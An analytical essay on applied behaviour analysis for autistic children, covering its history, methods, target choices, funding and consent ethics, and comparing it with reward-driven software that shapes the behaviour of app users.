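# AI systems that shape human behaviour and the precedent of applied behaviour analysis

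## What is applied behaviour analysis, and why compare AI with it?

Applied behaviour analysis (ABA) is a family of methods that change what people do by arranging what comes before and after their actions. Practitioners use it most often with autistic children. Autism is a lifelong condition that affects communication, social interaction and the need for routine, and about one in 31 American eight-year-olds has it. By 2019 every US state had laws or guidance requiring certain health plans to pay for ABA, according to *The Comprehensive Autism Care Demonstration* (2025), the National Academies' congressionally mandated review of the military's autism coverage. Many autistic adults say the therapy harmed them, while many parents and behaviour analysts credit it with teaching children to speak and to stop hurting themselves.

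Some AI systems now influence people in a similar way. A fitness app can learn which message gets a user walking, and a video feed can learn which clip keeps a viewer watching. In both cases, software measures a behaviour and adjusts what the person receives until the behaviour increases. People have argued about ABA for about sixty years, and much of that argument also applies to this software, especially the questions of who chooses the behaviour and how anyone would find out if the method did harm.

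### Operant conditioning

ABA rests on operant conditioning, a form of learning in which the consequences of an action make that action more or less frequent. The psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes that opened when the cat pressed a bar or slid a latch, and gave them fish when they got out. The cats escaped faster and faster. As *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* (2025) recounts, Thorndike concluded that success automatically strengthened whatever the cat had just done, without any insight on the cat's part. B. F. Skinner turned this idea into an experimental science. In his view, the contingency, the rule that links a behaviour to its consequence, shapes behaviour much as natural selection shapes species without a designer.

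The 1964 conference paper *Experimental manipulation of autistic behaviors and generalization into the home* illustrates most of this vocabulary with the case of one child. A six-year-old autistic boy came to a University of Washington laboratory each weekday. By arrangement, he arrived a little hungry. He echoed other people's words but did not use speech to communicate. The experimenter, whom the boy later learned to greet as "Mr. Risley", said "ice cream" several times a minute and gave him a bite of it when he echoed the words.

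That bite was positive reinforcement. Reinforcement is any consequence that makes the behaviour before it more frequent, and it is positive when it adds something. Only the effect matters, so a scolding can be a reinforcer for a child who wants attention, and a sweet that doesn't change behaviour isn't one. Negative reinforcement also makes behaviour more frequent, but by removing something. The boy's parents probably experienced it. He would chant a phrase louder and louder until he shrieked, and he stopped as soon as they answered him. The relief gave them a reason to answer next time.

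Punishment is a consequence that makes a behaviour less frequent. When the parents began sending the boy to his room for shrieking, the shrieking fell, though the chanting did not. Extinction means withholding whatever has kept a behaviour going until the behaviour dies away. It can be slow. At the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), the psychologist Ivar Lovaas treated children who injured themselves, and several did so thousands of times before extinction began to work, according to the University of Oregon's *Ivar Lovaas, 1927-2010*. (That history describes slaps and shocks as "negative reinforcement", a common slip. They are punishment.)

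Teaching a new behaviour takes other methods, because nobody can reward an act that never occurs. Shaping starts from something the learner already does and rewards closer and closer versions of the goal. Lovaas, Berberich and colleagues (1966), in *Acquisition of Imitative Speech by Schizophrenic Children*, used shaping to teach two mute children to imitate speech. Prompting means giving help that produces the right response, and fading means gradually withdrawing that help. The experimenter in Washington said "out the door", waited for the boy to repeat it, and opened the door. Over several days he cut the prompt to "out the", and then to a hand on the doorknob and a look, and the boy still said the whole phrase.

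A schedule of reinforcement is the rule for how often a reward comes. The boy's mother taught him jigsaw puzzles at home, first rewarding every piece, then every second piece, then only the finished puzzle. He worked faster as the rewards became less frequent, and he began doing puzzles by himself in play. This was a fixed-ratio schedule, which gives a reward after a set number of responses. A variable-ratio schedule gives one after a number of responses that changes unpredictably, and interval schedules go by elapsed time. Engineers have adopted these ideas. *BEP-IM* (2026), a design for rewarding drivers whose vehicles collect sensor data, cites the finding that intermittent rewards keep behaviour going better than constant ones.

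The paper's most telling experiment tested whether it mattered that the boy had to earn his ice cream by naming pictures. Once he was naming 7.5 pictures a minute, the experimenter kept giving him ice cream, but at random moments. His rate dropped immediately to 3.1 and then gradually to 1.9. When he had to name pictures to get ice cream again, it rose to 9.8. The experimenter had said "very good" after correct answers throughout, so praise alone had not kept him working. This was only one child and one reversal, but his results are hard to explain unless having to earn the ice cream made the difference.

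### One discrete trial, and a month of them

The unit of traditional ABA teaching is the discrete trial. A teacher puts a cup and a spoon on the table and says "touch the cup". The child touches the cup. The teacher says "that's right!", hands over a favourite toy for a few seconds, and marks the trial correct on a sheet. After a short pause, the next trial begins. If the child touches the spoon or does nothing, the National Professional Development Center on Autism Spectrum Disorders' *Discrete Trial Training* allows the teacher to correct the child and start again, prompt the right answer and reward it, or run another trial with less help. The teacher marks the sheet again whichever option they choose.

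What happens next depends on the marks. In *Effects of Antecedent and Consequence Secondary Targets on Intraverbal Teaching* (2026), a learner had five seconds to answer, and the first phase ran in blocks of five trials. A main target counted as mastered when he got at least four out of five right, without help, in three consecutive blocks. Here is an invented month of "touch the cup" under that rule, with four blocks each weekday.

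| Week | Help the teacher gives | Correct without help | What the teacher does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guides the child's hand | 4 of 100 | Switches to pointing at the cup |
| 2 | Points at the cup | 27 of 100 | Waits two seconds before pointing |
| 3 | Points only if the child hesitates | 49 of 100 | Stops pointing |
| 4 | None | 51 of 60 by Wednesday, when the child meets the rule | Starts on "touch the fork" |

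By the end, the child reliably does something he did not do before, and the teacher's behaviour has changed too, because she adjusted her help to each week's scores. Progress in a real month varies widely. Once his mother had taken over the teaching, the Washington boy learned about one new picture name per session, which would make about twenty in a month of weekday lessons. Life's *Screams, Slaps & Love* (1965) reports that Billy, a mute boy taught by Lovaas's team, needed "some 90,000 trials" to talk. The Washington boy had a head start because he already echoed speech.

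### From Skinner to a family of therapies

In 1968 Donald Baer, Montrose Wolf and Todd Risley published the article that still defines the field. It lists seven dimensions of ABA, and Penn State World Campus' *Roots in Applied Behavior Analysis* explains the first three. "Applied" means that the result matters in practice and improves someone's life. "Behavioral" means that the target for change is observable and measurable. "Analytic" means that the practitioner has demonstrated control over the behaviour, as in the ice-cream reversal. An observer can check the last two from the records, but whether someone's life is better is a judgement, and Penn State's definition leaves open who makes it.

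Lovaas had arrived at UCLA in 1961. He spent his first year on one nine-year-old, Beth. He and his students taught her for six hours a day, five days a week, and she learned 50 new words in a few months. The four children whom Life photographed in 1965 got no regular meals at first, only spoonfuls of food for right answers. Staff hugged and played with them, but also slapped them and, as a last resort, gave them electric shocks. In 1970 Lovaas began a project with much younger children, and his 1987 report that nearly half of them had "recovered" made the approach famous.

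That project is the model for early intensive behavioural intervention (EIBI), which is ABA for young children, given mostly one to one for many hours a week over a year or more. Lovaas's version took up to 40 hours a week and relied on discrete trials. By the later 1980s researchers were reporting that children taught heavily with such trials failed to carry skills into new settings, waited for prompts, seldom spoke spontaneously and tried to escape the lessons.

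Naturalistic developmental behavioural interventions (NDBIs) grew out of that experience. The label comes from *Naturalistic Developmental Behavioral Interventions* (Schreibman, Dawson and colleagues, 2015), written by thirteen researchers, several of whom had developed such methods. According to *Educational Interventions for Children and Youth with Autism*, the roots go back to 1975, when Betty Hart and Todd Risley introduced incidental teaching, in which the child starts the exchange and the adult builds a lesson on it. In an NDBI, the teaching happens during play and daily routines, and the reward follows naturally from the act. A child who says "car" gets the car to play with, whereas an older programme might have given candy. Schreibman and colleagues are firm that this is still ABA. The adult still sets up a cue, waits for a response and controls what follows, sometimes by keeping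 the toy in sight but out of reach.

"ABA" can refer to very different things. The National Academies describe it as "a set of intervention practices" and count 20 focused practices supported by evidence, which an analyst selects from and combines. Forty-hour programmes are not typical, at least among military families. Of the children who received ABA under military health coverage between 2018 and 2023, 60 per cent had less than five hours a week and 4 per cent had 20 or more. Neither supporters nor critics can therefore assume that evidence about one form of ABA applies to another. For example, good results from play-based teaching do not justify a 40-hour programme of drills, nor is the use of shocks in 1965 evidence of what happens in play-based sessions today.

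### How software learns from a reward signal

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that borrows its name from this tradition, trains a system by trial and error. The designers choose a reward signal, a number that the system is built to increase. Suppose a walking app can send any of three messages, and the reward signal is the number of steps the user takes in the next hour. The app stores an estimate for each message of how many steps will follow it. After each message it updates the estimate:

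new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (steps counted − old estimate)

If the estimate for one message is 400 steps and the user walks 900 after receiving it, the app raises the estimate to 450. Nine times out of ten, the app sends the message with the highest estimate. The tenth time, it picks at random, in case another message works better than its record suggests. After some weeks, it mostly sends whatever has got this user walking, without any theory of why it works. Larger systems replace the three stored numbers with a neural network and may choose among millions of items or write the message themselves, but they also act, measure the result and adjust.

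The app and the user may both be learning here. The app adjusts its messages according to the step count, and if those messages work as rewards, they change how much the user walks. In a discrete trial, the teacher likewise uses the score sheet to adjust the teaching, while the toy influences what the child does.

The two cases share a structure. Someone picks a target, a person or device measures it, and the consequences change according to the measurements. The person whose behaviour changes may have had no part in any of this. The Washington boy did not decide that he should name pictures, and he did not keep the records. An app's user may not know that there is a reward signal.

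The parallel has limits. A therapist in the room can see a child crying and stop, whereas the walking app records only steps. A behaviour analyst also names the target behaviour in advance, while a system built to increase minutes of use may reinforce habits that nobody chose. But an adult using an app is freer than a six-year-old in a laboratory, because the adult can usually delete the app and the child cannot leave.

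### Who has compared them before

Behaviour analysts have mostly treated the software as the learner. A September 2025 post on the blog of the Association for Behavior Analysis International (ABAI), the field's professional association, begins by noting that AI designers imitated reinforcement in animals. The post argues that because consequences shape these systems, their behaviour can be as hard to predict as an animal's, and behaviour analysts should study it with the same basic experiments. For example, they could put an AI system on a simple schedule of reinforcement and see whether it pauses after each reward, as laboratory animals do. The author found no such studies, but only did a quick Google search. The post says little about the people AI affects, apart from a remark that humans have "ceded considerable influence over their lives" to something they do not understand. A postscript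 mentions autistic critics of ABA.

Grace Taylor Rae comes from the opposite side. Her essay *Dissolving the Behavioral-Tech-Industrial Complex*, published in about 2021 on the autistic-run website NeuroClastic, treats ABA and the technology industry as one business. Platforms collect data on behaviour and sell advertising meant to change it, while private equity firms buy up autism services. She sees the two meet in the teaching of eye contact. ABA has long trained autistic children to make it, and researchers had tested Google Glass, a computer worn as spectacles, for teaching them to look people in the face. Rae argues persuasively that money goes to whoever can measure and alter behaviour. But she says little about how a platform's rewards work on a user, and she offers much weaker support when she extends her argument to policing and eugenics.

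*Automating autism* (Keyes, 2020) makes the most careful of these arguments, though it doesn't compare mechanisms either. Keyes, who writes as an autistic researcher, examined 82 papers on diagnosing autism by machine learning, along with publicity from Daivergent, a company that hires autistic people to label data for AI. Keyes found that both the papers and the publicity portray autistic people as unable to understand or report their own minds. One research team called the parents the "participants", although the data came from their children, some as old as 17. Keyes presents ABA as a consequence of this portrayal, because if a person's account of herself does not count as knowledge, others can treat her over her objections. *Autism Robot Therapy, Remediation, and Mimetic Disabling* (Roderick, 2024) draws on Keyes to link therapy robots to the same aim of bringing a child as close to "normal"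 as possible.

Keyes describes ABA as training centred on aversives, unpleasant consequences used to reduce a behaviour. That description fits the work at UCLA in 1965 much better than it fits a naturalistic developmental behavioural intervention (NDBI). Keyes's main argument doesn't depend on it, though, because the argument is about whose objections are taken seriously. Keyes argues that the usual principles of AI ethics, fairness, accountability and transparency, each presuppose an injured person who can complain and be believed. If the designers have already decided that the person cannot know her own interests, those principles give her no way to object.

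## Who chooses the behaviour that is to be changed?

In ABA, adults have usually chosen which behaviour to change. Ivar Lovaas's group at UCLA recorded their choices unusually frankly in a manual for parents and teachers, *Teaching Developmentally Disabled Children* (Lovaas, Ackerman and colleagues, 1981). They advised starting with three commands: "Sit down", "Hands quiet" and "Look at me".

### Sitting, looking and quiet hands

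To teach "Look at me", the adult sits facing the child and gives the command every five to ten seconds. A look counts if it comes within two seconds and lasts for at least one. If the child doesn't look, the adult holds a piece of food level with her eyes. After ten successes in a row, she begins hiding the food in her hand, and later she makes the child hold his gaze for longer before she gives him the food. The manual has a similar procedure for "Hug me". The first hug is a momentary touch of cheeks, and the adult works up to hugs of five or ten seconds while gradually giving fewer rewards.

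The book uses this order for practical reasons. Sitting is easy to teach, so adult and child both succeed early, and a child who is flapping his arms may miss what the teacher says. Still hands and eye contact were supposed to make later lessons possible. The reading list includes Robert Koegel's 1972 study of self-stimulation and learning, but the chapter on eye contact cites no evidence that a child must look at a teacher's face to learn from her. The book also values control for its own sake. It says the sitting lesson might be some parents' first experience of "explicit control over their child".

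In *Behavioral Treatment and Normal Educational and Intellectual Functioning in Young Autistic Children*, Lovaas (1987) counted rocking, hand-flapping, gazing at lights, lining up objects and smelling things as "self-stimulation", his group's term for repetitive movements and similar habits. Play counted as appropriate only when the child used a toy for its intended purpose, such as pushing a truck along the floor. Observers agreed on self-stimulation 91 per cent of the time and on appropriate play 85 per cent. Yet Lovaas admitted that the simple, repetitive play of a young non-autistic child was hard to tell apart from self-stimulation. Agreement that a boy is lining up his cars also doesn't establish a reason to stop him.

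In the first year of the 1987 programme, therapists aimed to reduce self-stimulation and aggression, build compliance with simple requests, and teach imitation and the beginnings of toy play. They therefore tried to reduce self-stimulation such as hand-flapping as well as hitting, although hand-flapping injures no one.

The standard for success was an ordinary childhood. Lovaas classed a child as functioning normally if he had an average IQ and passed first grade in an ordinary class, and reported that school staff found such children "indistinguishable from their normal friends". McEachin, Smith and Lovaas (1993) used the same word for eight of the nine most successful children, whose results on tests of intelligence and everyday skills matched those of average children. Blending in was a goal of the project as well as a reported result. Staff sometimes withheld a child's diagnosis from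 his preschool, and if the school came to know him as autistic during the first year, they encouraged the family to enrol him in a different one.

There was a serious case for this aim at the time. Lovaas cited a 1970 follow-up by the psychiatrist Michael Rutter in which more than 60 per cent of autistic children remained severely handicapped, living in hospitals or other protective settings. A child who could pass in an ordinary classroom might escape that. The manual gave advice on haircuts and fashionable clothes for a similar reason, reporting that other people ridiculed and avoided disabled children on sight. It also warned parents against struggling for an unattainable "ideal of normalcy". Still, if the problem is that other people shun a child who flaps his hands, the programme changes only the child.

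The authors believed that the choice of services had become "more democratic" over the years because consumers, by which they meant parents, had more say. About the child, they told the adult reader, "You are the boss, you make the decisions."

### Targets that few people dispute

The same manual has chapters on eating, dressing, brushing teeth and using the toilet. It also covers how to ask for things, and offers sign language for children who have trouble learning to speak. For self-injury, it tells the adult to count each blow or bite, normally for 14 days before treatment, so that she can tell whether the treatment is working. If the child's life is in danger, she starts treatment at once.

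Some target behaviours clearly benefit the child. A girl who stops hitting her head is safer whether or not anyone is watching. A child who learns to ask for help also gains some control, since she can now get an adult to do something. Making eye contact on command mostly benefits the adult. Some targets benefit both. Using a toilet, for example, spares carers a great deal of work and gives the child comfort and privacy.

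Even when nobody disputes the goal, someone has to decide how much distress to accept for faster progress. Some toilet-training programmes use overcorrection, in which a child who has an accident must repeatedly practise the correct steps or clean up. *Resolving Barriers to Continence for Children with Disabilities* describes a parent who stopped using it because the child was distressed. In another case, a participant self-injured while sitting on the toilet, so the investigators dropped overcorrection, shortened the sits and relied on rewards. The self-injury decreased, but so did successful use of the toilet, and the review judged the revised training "safer but less effective".

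### Criticism from inside the field

Behaviour analysts were arguing about which behaviours to change long before autistic adults joined the public debate. In 1972 Richard Winett and Robin Winkler reviewed 14 classroom studies from the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, the field's main journal. Their subtitle, "Be still, be quiet, be docile", summed up what they thought the researchers had been rewarding. The researchers generally treated talking, moving about and looking around as problems, and assumed that a good class was an orderly one. Winett and Winkler concluded that behaviour modification had done very little to improve bad schools. They wanted freer classrooms, with room for singing and laughing.

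In a reply published in the same journal that year, *Behavior modification in the classroom*, O'Leary (1972) called Winett and Winkler's conclusion a "sweeping over-generalization" and listed studies they had left out, from elementary schools to colleges. They had described the model pupil that behaviour modifiers supposedly wanted as silent and motionless, but O'Leary could not find a teacher or researcher in the literature who wanted such a child. He also doubted that a free classroom would suit children with marked social and academic problems.

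O'Leary was right that 14 articles could not represent the whole field, but he accepted the general warning and agreed that practitioners should "seriously question the behaviors" they were being asked to change. In a school, the request usually comes from the teacher. A teacher with thirty pupils has good reason to want quiet, but a study that measures only time spent in a seat does not show whether the pupils learned more arithmetic.

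Disobedience is still a common target. *A Multilevel Meta-Analysis of Single-Case Research on Interventions for Externalizing Behavior Problems*, which covers children and adolescents generally, recorded non-compliance as the problem in 23 per cent of cases and oppositional or stubborn behaviour in another 21 per cent. Aggression accounted for 37 per cent. These labels cover very different situations. Non-compliance, for example, includes both refusing to hold hands beside a busy road and refusing to do a pointless worksheet.

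James Holland, who had written a textbook with Skinner, made a deeper criticism in a 1978 article, "Behaviorism: Part of the Problem or Part of the Solution?" He argued from the field's own theory that if contingencies produce behaviour, lasting change means altering the contingencies that people live under. Yet most programmes set up special rewards in a special place to fix one person at a time. They treated the alcoholic and the prisoner but left alone the social arrangements that kept producing alcoholism and crime. Holland thought that behaviour modifiers worked this way because of their own contingencies, since the institutions that employed them did not want to be changed.

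Suppose an autistic boy covers his ears and rocks in a noisy classroom. A practitioner can reward him for keeping his hands down, or the school can reduce the noise. The first option is cheaper for the school and its results are easy for the practitioner to graph, but the boy still has to sit in the noise. Holland's argument gives practitioners a reason to look at the surroundings before they choose which of the child's behaviours to change. It does not show that individual teaching is wrong, because a child who can't yet ask for water needs to learn how, whatever the school does.

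### Asking people whether the goal is worth having

Also in 1978, Montrose Wolf, who had helped write the field's founding article ten years earlier, proposed that researchers ask the people concerned whether they found an intervention's goals, methods and effects acceptable. He called this acceptability social validity. The proposal was awkward for behaviourists, who had built their science on what an observer can count and distrusted reports of feelings. Wolf argued that they had no other way to support their claim to be working on socially important problems.

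Wolf's test depends on whom researchers ask. If the goal is sitting quietly for twenty minutes, the teacher may rate it highly, the parents may be unsure, and the child may hate it. Averaging their scores would hide the disagreement, and Wolf gave no rule for whose opinion should prevail. Parents and teachers are also easier to survey than a four-year-old who doesn't speak. Researchers can get some evidence from such a child by offering two versions of a lesson and recording which one she goes to, but her choice is evidence only about those two versions, and she may not want either.

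Most studies do not address who chooses the behaviour to be changed. In a 2019 survey of the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis* from 1999 to 2016, Ferguson and colleagues found a social validity measure in about 12 per cent of articles.

Research on young autistic children has a similar gap at an earlier stage, when researchers decide what counts as a problem. Bottema-Beutel and colleagues (2025), in *Research Review*, examined 102 group studies of non-drug interventions for autistic children up to age eight. Each study measured some behaviour that its researchers meant to reduce or eliminate.

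| What the study provided | Share of the 102 studies |
|---|---|
| Named reducing behaviour as a purpose of the study or intervention | 62% |
| A reason for reducing the behaviour | 33% |
| Some account of how the researchers understood the behaviour | 28% |
| A conceptual definition | 8% |

The review includes interventions other than ABA, so these figures describe autism research more widely. Researchers who gave no reason for changing a behaviour may still have had one. Some may have thought it too obvious to state, which is reasonable for head-banging but much less so for hand-flapping.

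The measuring tools make this worse. Bottema-Beutel and colleagues found that all but one of the scales and subscales in the ten most common measures covered behaviour that was unusual but harmless, or mixed it with harmful behaviour. If a score on a mixed scale falls, a reader cannot tell whether the child has stopped biting people or stopped rocking. Parents supplied many of the ratings. They know their children well and have to live with the behaviour, but they can be worn out by behaviour that does not hurt the child. *Systematic Review of the Measurement Properties of Tools*, an earlier review of such measures, explicitly includes in its definition of a behaviour problem anything that creates difficulty for the child "and/or those who take care of them", including non-compliance.

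### What payment rewards

In the United States, whoever pays for ABA also influences its goals. Providers bill for most direct therapy in 15-minute units, so they earn more when a child attends for longer. Insurers cover ABA as treatment for a medical condition, and they expect a plan that ties each goal to the child's diagnosis and reports measurable progress. This favours targets that a technician can count within a session. A goal such as "makes eye contact in eight of ten trials" is easier to authorise and renew than "has a friend", even if the family cares much more about friendship.

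The long week came before insurance coverage, however. In 1981 Lovaas and colleagues suggested 20 to 60 hours a week of one-to-one teaching, when much of the work fell to parents and to students who would do it for little or no money. They expected a child to start with three or four teaching programmes and perhaps have 30 or 40 running at once a year later. Insurance coverage turned that workload into revenue. It also put many clinicians in an awkward position, because the person who recommends the number of hours often works for the company that bills for them.

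Much of the funding for applied behaviour analysis (ABA) is public. Medicaid, the joint federal and state health programme for people on low incomes, must cover medically necessary care for children. In 2014 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which oversees Medicaid, told states that this duty extended to autism services. Spending on ABA then grew quickly in many states. In December 2024 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services reported that Indiana had made at least $56 million in improper Medicaid payments for ABA during 2019 and 2020. The auditors have since reported similar problems in other states, including Wisconsin and Maine. An improper payment is not necessarily fraud, since missing paperwork is enough to make a payment improper, but the audits show that states were paying for hours of therapy without reliable records of what happened in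 them.

The growth also attracted investors. A study in *JAMA Pediatrics* in January 2026 counted 574 autism therapy centres owned by private equity firms, which buy companies to raise their profits and usually sell them within a few years. These firms have a clear reason to fill every available hour with therapy. The count alone does not show that their centres recommend more therapy than others or choose different goals.

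Providers reply that the alternative is often no therapy at all. Families commonly wait months for a place, and someone has to fund new clinics and staff training. If states cut rates or add paperwork, clinics may close, and the children with the greatest needs may be the first to lose out. This is a good argument for keeping services open but a weaker one for any particular number of hours, because a family on a waiting list wants help and may have no view on whether it should take ten hours a week or thirty. Most children with military coverage had less than five hours a week, so not all payers end up funding long weeks.

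Lovaas had also appealed to the people who pay. In 1987 he compared the cost of a full-time teacher for two years, about $40,000, with the cost of a lifetime in an institution, nearly $2 million. If that comparison holds, the child and the taxpayer both gain. But a saving to the taxpayer is evidence that the child's life has improved only when the same change produces both, as it would if she learned to live more independently.

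### Three choosers for an AI system

Someone must also choose the behaviour that an AI system reinforces. This can be the user, a third party such as an employer or a school, or the company that runs the system.

Users who choose their own goals have reason to pick changes they expect to be glad of later, such as walking more or drinking less, and they can drop a goal that turns out badly. This arrangement is the furthest from that of a small child in a discrete trial, but users still choose from the options a company gives them, and they sometimes choose in order to satisfy somebody else. An autistic adult who asks an app for help with eye contact before a job interview makes her own decision, but she makes it because of how she expects the interviewer to react.

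A third party tends to target behaviour that loses it money or causes it trouble. An employer may reward short customer calls, and a school may reward pupils for keeping their eyes on the screen. Sometimes everyone gains, as when a haulage firm rewards drivers for braking gently. In other cases, the person in charge defines good behaviour as whatever makes the place easier to run, as Winett and Winkler saw in classrooms. Holland's argument also applies. If call-centre staff keep taking long breaks, the employer can buy software that rewards short ones, or it can find out why the staff are exhausted.

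The company has reason to pick a number tied to its income, such as minutes of use, purchases or renewed subscriptions. A system built to raise that number can reinforce habits that nobody chose, such as checking the app in bed for one user and arguing with strangers for another. A parent or colleague can object to "sits for five minutes" in a behaviour analyst's plan, but nobody had the chance to follow O'Leary's advice and question these habits in advance.

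These choosers can overlap in a single product. A user of a walking app might set herself a goal of 8,000 steps a day. One message typically gets her to walk 600 extra steps and open the app once, while another gets her to walk 300 extra steps and open it four times. The system learns to send the first message if its reward signal is steps, and the second if it is app openings. Either way, her screen shows the same goal and she walks a little more than before, so she can't easily tell which number the system is trained to increase.

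Suppose an employer pays for a walking app, and the employer's insurer gives a discount if 70 per cent of staff reach 8,000 steps a day. The most profitable people to encourage are those who already walk about 7,500. Someone who manages 2,000 might benefit much more from a daily walk, but he is unlikely to reach the threshold, so a system trained on the discount would learn not to encourage him.

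## Can someone else consent for the person being changed?

A four-year-old cannot legally consent to ABA, so a parent consents for her. This is called proxy consent. Parents give it for haircuts and for heart surgery, and nobody could raise a child without it. It is harder to justify for ABA than for a haircut, because the parent is agreeing to change how the child behaves and possibly what she likes.

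### Rules for deciding on someone's behalf

Doctors and courts mostly apply the best-interests standard to young children, which means that the proxy should choose whatever does the child the most good overall. Much then depends on the proxy's idea of a good life. A father can follow the standard whether he approves lessons in keeping his daughter's hands still because he thinks blending in will protect her from bullies, or refuses them because he thinks flapping calms her.

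Under substituted judgement, the proxy tries to choose as the person herself would if she could. This works best for an adult who had settled values before an illness left her unable to decide. A four-year-old has not yet formed such values. Her parents can try to imagine what she will think at thirty, but the therapy may help to form that opinion, so her later approval would be weaker evidence that they chose well than later resentment would be that they chose badly.

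In "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980), the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that parents' choices are limited by rights held in trust for their children. A child can't use these rights yet, but adults can violate them now by closing off options before she is old enough to choose. One of his examples was Amish parents who wanted to end their children's schooling after the eighth grade. Both sides of the ABA dispute can use Feinberg's argument. Supporters can say that a child who cannot ask for help has fewer futures open to her, and critics can say the same of a child who spent her early childhood in drills and never found out what she enjoyed.

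Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, goes further for adults. It recognises that disabled people have the same legal capacity as anyone else and obliges states to give them the support they need to use it. In 2014 the committee that monitors the treaty concluded that states must replace guardianship with supported decision-making, in which the disabled person decides with help such as plain-language documents or a trusted friend. If nobody can find out what she wants despite real effort, her supporters should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences rather than their own view of her interests. Children come under Article 7, which keeps their best interests as a primary consideration but gives them a right to express their views, with help suited to their age and disability. The United States has signed the convention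 but not ratified it.

People may wrongly assume that someone can't take part in a decision. *Challenges and best practices for recruiting families of children with intellectual disabilities* describes a study in which parents of children with fragile X syndrome, an inherited cause of intellectual disability, rated how well their children could manage each part of agreeing to research. The parents of 74 per cent of the girls and 32 per cent of the boys thought no part was entirely beyond their child.

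### Wilkenfeld and McCarthy's argument

Wilkenfeld and McCarthy (2020), in *Ethical Concerns with Applied Behavior Analysis for Autism Spectrum “Disorder”*, argue that a parent's permission does not make a dominant form of ABA ethical. They mainly criticise the kind of programme that Lovaas developed at UCLA, with 25 to 40 hours of therapy a week. They assume for the sake of argument that autism is a disability, that ABA changes the behaviour it targets, and that parents may have the authority to decide.

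They first separate that authority from the child's autonomy. Someone entitled to make a decision can still be obliged to take certain things into account. They argue that even toddlers have an interest in acting on their desires without interference, and another in turning the things they like into lasting pursuits. A parent can sometimes override these interests but may not ignore them.

Wilkenfeld and McCarthy imagine Patient X, an autistic boy who shakes his arms, follows every professional wrestling match and stops going to school because the noise overwhelms him. Therapists reward him for doing things unconnected with wrestling, and he stops mentioning it. They argue that this violates his autonomy whether or not he still cares about wrestling. If he no longer cares, the therapy has closed off part of the person he was becoming, which they compare to giving a gay teenager a pill that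 makes him straight. If he still cares but has learned to hide it, the therapy has trained him to act against his own inclinations, which they compare to training gay people to live in heterosexual marriages.

Wilkenfeld and McCarthy think ABA is more likely to teach children to hide their feelings than to change them. The studies that support ABA measure behaviour, and autistic adults who went through the training often say they learned to perform. Wilkenfeld and McCarthy quote one of these adults, Max Sparrow, who wrote that lessons in eye contact and still hands produce "an Autistic who can fake being not-autistic". This evidence is suggestive at best. A study that measures only behaviour cannot show whether a child's feelings changed.

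Parents' own autonomy suffers too, according to the paper, because consent means little without alternatives. Professionals often present ABA as the only method, schools press for it, and in many states it was the only autism treatment that state health insurance covered. Parents also get poor information. Advocates of ABA still cited a 1999 Surgeon General's report that relied heavily on Lovaas's study of 19 children, and a parent who hears only about benefits cannot weigh them against possible harms. But not all parents simply accept what professionals tell them. *Parent perspectives on services available to autistic children in Canada* surveyed 87 parents, and ethical worries strongly influenced which therapies they found acceptable. Visible results, such as new skills, also influenced them, but the effort of hiding something is hard for a parent to see.

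Wilkenfeld and McCarthy allow one exception, for behaviour as dangerous as pica, a condition that leads some autistic children to eat things that aren't food. They think ABA may be justified in such cases if no less disruptive method exists and the therapists leave the child's other behaviour alone.

### Table manners and vaccinations

The obvious difficulty with the Patient X argument is that all parents train their children. A mother who wants her son to eat with a fork praises him when he does and withholds his pudding when he doesn't. Either he comes to prefer the fork, or he still wants to use his fingers but restrains himself in company. The argument implies that she has violated his autonomy in both cases, which can't be right.

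Wilkenfeld and McCarthy anticipate the objection, using laziness as their example. They reply that laziness is arguably a moral failing, which autism is not, and that even laziness would not justify 25 to 40 hours of therapy a week. The first reply doesn't help with table manners, because eating with one's fingers isn't a moral failing and is polite in much of the world. The second reply is much better. A few reminders at dinner take up little of a boy's day, while 40 hours of therapy a week take up nearly half of a young child's waking hours. But the argument then depends on the number of hours, so it is weaker against a programme of three hours a week.

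Vaccination overrides a child's refusal more forcefully than most ABA does, since an adult may have to hold a screaming toddler still. Wilkenfeld and McCarthy accept that even pressuring parents to vaccinate might be reasonable. An injection takes seconds, protects against serious disease and doesn't change what the child likes or dislikes. Training a girl not to flap her hands takes far longer, does not protect her from disease and tries to stop her doing something she likes. A parent's consent can reasonably carry much more weight for vaccination than for this kind of training.

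Teaching speech doesn't fit the argument well either. A girl who learns to say "water" has a new way of getting something she already wanted, so the training hasn't replaced her desire or made her act against it. Wilkenfeld and McCarthy agree that language is a reasonable goal but object to using ABA to reach it, because it pays too little attention to what the child thinks and feels. They add that many children who don't speak communicate well in other ways, and that adults should learn to listen. That is a fair point about a child who communicates well with signs or a speaking tablet, but it doesn't help a child who has toothache and cannot tell anyone.

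Published replies have mostly addressed the neurodiversity movement's wider criticism of ABA, which is that autism is a natural human variation and doesn't need correcting. *In Defense of Applied Behavior Analysis and Evidence-Based Practice* points to methods that already serve the movement's values, such as finding out what a child prefers and giving her devices to communicate with. Graber and Graber (2023), in *Applied Behavior Analysis and the Abolitionist Neurodiversity Critique*, likewise find "an important congruence" between the two perspectives on autism. These replies show that ABA can be more respectful than its critics acknowledge, but they do not justify the forty-hour programme. Lutz (2025), in *Applied Behavior Analysis in the Crosshairs*, argues that critics wrongly assume typical intelligence in profoundly autistic people. This somewhat weakens Wilkenfeld and McCarthy's remarks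 about children who do not speak, but it does not undermine their main argument, which relies only on a toddler's likes and dislikes.

### What the ethics code requires

Someone who can't give legally valid consent can still give or withhold assent, which is agreement in words or conduct. The Behavior Analyst Certification Board (BACB) certifies practitioners, chiefly in the United States. Its *Ethics Code for Behavior Analysts* (2020), which took effect in January 2022, requires an analyst seeking consent to explain the purpose of the therapy, the procedures, the time they will take and the risks. A parent can refuse or withdraw consent "at any time without adverse consequences", and the analyst must seek consent again before making substantial changes.

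The child gets much less, because analysts must obtain her assent only "when applicable" and the standard on consent has no instructions for what to do if she withdraws it. The Board first defined assent in September 2021, in a glossary entry about behaviour that shows willingness to take part. It left the criteria for assent to research review committees and service organisations. *Contextualizing Contemporary Research Ethics Policies and Practices in Significant Historical Events* gives the invented example of an analyst who assesses extremely dangerous behaviour and wants to study a new procedure. The code's research standard calls for assent "when relevant", and the analyst can't tell whether that includes her clients.

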